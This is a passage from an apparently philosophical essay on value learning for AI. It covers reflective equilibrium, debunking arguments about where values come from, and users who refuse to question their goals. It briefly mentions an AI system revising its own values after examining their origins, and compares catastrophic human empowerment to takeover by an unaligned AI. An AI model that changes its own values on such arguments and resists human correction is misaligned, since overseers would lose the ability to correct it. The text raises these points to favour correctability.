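A designer might hope that careful reflection would expose bad goals. The best-known account of such reflection is John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium. A person starts with the moral judgements they feel confident about when calm and informed, and looks for general principles that explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, they revise or drop whichever seems less credible. They continue until their principles and judgements fit together.

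Richard Brandt objected in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that this can't justify the result. Making beliefs more coherent gives us reason to trust them only if some of them were credible to begin with, and being confident in a belief doesn't make it credible.

A simple model shows why. Suppose $n$ independent judgements all support the same answer to a yes-or-no question, each has a probability $r$ of being right, and the two answers were equally likely beforehand. The probability that the shared answer is right is

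$$\frac{r^n}{r^n + (1-r)^n}$$

If $r$ is 0.6, ten judgements that agree are right about 98% of the time. If $r$ is 0.5, they are right half the time, however many there are, and if $r$ is 0.4, they are right less than 2% of the time. Agreement therefore makes a starting point more reliable if $r$ is above 0.5 and less reliable if it is below, and someone who knows only that the judgements agree can't tell which has happened.

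Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath developed the objection in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). They imagine someone who is confident, on calm consideration, that people are sometimes morally required to kill at random. He follows the method correctly and still believes this. Kelly and McGrath think his belief is unreasonable, so following the method correctly can't be enough. The obvious repair is to let people begin only with judgements they have good reason to hold, but most of the task would then be deciding which judgements those are, and the method doesn't tell them how.

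This is a serious problem for a value learner that trusts whatever people conclude in a house like Gloor's. Ruth and the killer in Kelly and McGrath's example might both come out with more orderly versions of the values they went in with.

Street can avoid Brandt's objection because she doesn't treat reflective equilibrium as evidence about an independent truth. For her, Ruth should do whatever follows from Ruth's own values once they are in equilibrium, so those values don't need to be credible first. Carlsmith describes the drawback in *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?* If the end of an inquiry is correct simply because the inquiry ended there, the inquiry could drift towards maximising the number of bricks, and that would then be the right answer.

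### Values that come from chance

In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), the philosopher G. A. Cohen writes that he accepted the distinction between statements that are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements that are true because of how the world is. So did most of his contemporaries at Oxford, where he had studied, but people of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen could have gone to Harvard, and thought that he would then probably have rejected it too. This disturbed him, because having studied at Oxford is no reason to think that the distinction is sound.

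Chance is only one meaning of "arbitrary", but Cohen's example shows why it can matter. The students at Harvard were as clever as he was and had heard much the same arguments. If where he studied explains his belief better than the arguments do, he has less reason to think he is right.

Dale and Saad use a more extreme case to explain evolutionary debunking. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you have lost your reason for holding it. In a debunking argument, natural selection plays the role of the pill. If selection shaped people's values independently of moral truth, people aren't justified in holding them, and a designer who aligns an AI system with human preferences may be aligning it with mistaken values.

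Dale and Saad call such arguments extremely controversial, and consider the ones that target every value at once the least plausible. If all human values are unreliable, a designer can't solve the problem by telling the system to follow the true moral theory, because the judgement that it should do so is unreliable too. Narrower arguments challenge only some values, and someone who accepts one can correct those values by relying on the rest. Philosophers have used such arguments against selfishness, the desire for retribution, and the belief that humans matter more than other animals.

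Dale and Saad point out that a constructivist's values can still be open to debunking. Their origin might seem harmless under constructivism because values would be like table manners. If manners had developed differently, different manners would be correct, and nobody would have missed a truth about them. But suppose that Ruth thinks wasting food is always wrong, and that on reflection she would drop this belief if she learned how evolution had produced it. On Street's view, the belief is then mistaken by Ruth's own standards. Similarly, if Ruth prefers to take the best evidence into account, a system that serves her preferences already has a reason to tell her where they came from.

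This would affect some of her values more than others. If she distrusts people from the next valley because of stories her grandfather told her, learning that he invented them removes her reason. Learning how she came to like writing doesn't undermine the liking in the same way, because it isn't a claim that her aunt might have got wrong.

Dale and Saad don't want AI systems to act freely on such arguments, because a wrong response could make a safe system dangerous, while a correct one wouldn't make a dangerous system safe. They would rather have a system that changes its values too little and lets people correct it. They suggest a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which can act only when most or all of them agree, so that an argument that misled one member would usually result in inaction. They also warn that a system trained to examine where values come from may examine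 its own and discover that people chose them.

### Doubting with the values one has

In *Created Already in Motion* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that no argument could persuade a mind with nothing in it, just as no program could run on a rock. He draws on Lewis Carroll's story of a tortoise who accepts a set of premises but not the conclusion. Each time Achilles adds a premise linking the two, the tortoise asks for another. Adding premises never helps, because the tortoise has no disposition to move from premises to a conclusion. A mind needs some such disposition before it can reason, and it needs to care about something before a moral argument can persuade it.

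On Street's (2012) account in *Coming to Terms with Contingency*, Ruth can examine any of her values in light of the others. She can also study what caused them all, as a psychologist might. But if she sets them all aside to ask whether they are correct, nothing is left that could count as an answer.

When Ruth worries that she wants to write only because of a present from her aunt, she is applying her own standard that important choices shouldn't depend on accidents. Her worry is one of her current reflective preferences, so a system that starts from those preferences has to take it into account. The system could show her any information it has about where her goals came from and check which ones she still endorses. Part of the origin objection then becomes a reason to let people revise their goals rather than to choose a different starting point.

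This reply is limited because people can correct a goal by reflecting on its origin only if that origin conflicts with another of their values. Caligula could learn that he is cruel only because of a childhood fever, find this interesting, and remain cruel. Cohen, too, relied on his own standards when he worried about Oxford, and he could use them to recognize that something had gone wrong without learning what to believe instead.

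### People who don't want to question their goals

Dai thinks that researchers too often imagine an AI system's user as someone like themselves, unsure about their values and keen to reflect on them. In a comment under the post *Reminder: Morality is unsolved*, he accepts that a system could help such a person by giving them a safe place to think, as in his two-stage scheme. But he doubts that most people are like this. Many aren't willing to question their moral beliefs, and some people's values can change in extreme ways through ordinary contact with others, without careful thought.

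These are different dangers. Suppose that Ruth's uncle is certain that his religion is true, and wants his assistant to keep every argument against it away from him and his children. He has thought about this and fully endorses it. A system that served his current goals would entrench them, possibly much more thoroughly than he could alone. His neighbour takes up a new cause every year from whoever he met last. A system that served the neighbour would magnify whichever cause he held when he gained the power to act on it. Dai is especially worried about people like the neighbour. He argues that giving them godlike power could be as catastrophic as a takeover by an unaligned AI system, since in both cases nearly random values would shape the universe.

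Gloor, replying in the same discussion, shares the practical worry. He calls morality "real but under-defined", meaning that several answers may be reasonable while others are clearly wrong. A fourteen-year-old who adopts Ayn Rand's philosophy after reading one book could be making a mistake, even if there is no single correct philosophy. Gloor still thinks people have to settle some assumptions before they can reach a conclusion, and he trusts some of his own intuitions more than AI-assisted reflection.

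Dai asked whether Gloor would have advised people a thousand years ago to settle their assumptions by intuition and, if not, why people now shouldn't wait until they can compare where different assumptions lead. This is a good question about decisions that can wait. It also suggests that a system shouldn't make the uncle's present views permanent, even if he asks it to, because he might regret it and be unable to undo it.

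But whoever refused the uncle would need a standard for doing so. Dai's standard is that people should be open to careful philosophical questioning of their values. The uncle rejects this because he thinks faith is a virtue and clever arguments lead people astray. Dai himself thinks nobody should be confident about the nature of morality. If a designer can override the uncle for refusing to question his faith, the uncle can fairly ask why the designer's commitment to questioning shouldn't be overridden too.

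Gloor thinks that if alignment researchers proposed a particular way for people to reflect and share influence over the future, they would in practice have to convince others that they were trying to be fair and had done a reasonable job. He is also reluctant to override people who care more about their life goals than about their own suffering, even where his own concern for reducing suffering might favor doing so.

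The objection from legitimacy is weakest when someone's goals would harm other people. Caligula's victims can resist him without a moral theory that he accepts. The uncle's children have a similar claim, since they may one day want to hear the arguments he keeps from them. A designer can therefore limit what the assistant does to the children without deciding whether the religion is true.

The objection is much stronger when the uncle asks only that nobody argue with *him*. An assistant could still tell him that counterarguments exist. But if he doesn't want to hear them, a designer who exposes him to them anyway would have to claim to know better than he does how he should live, and he never agreed to let the designer decide that.
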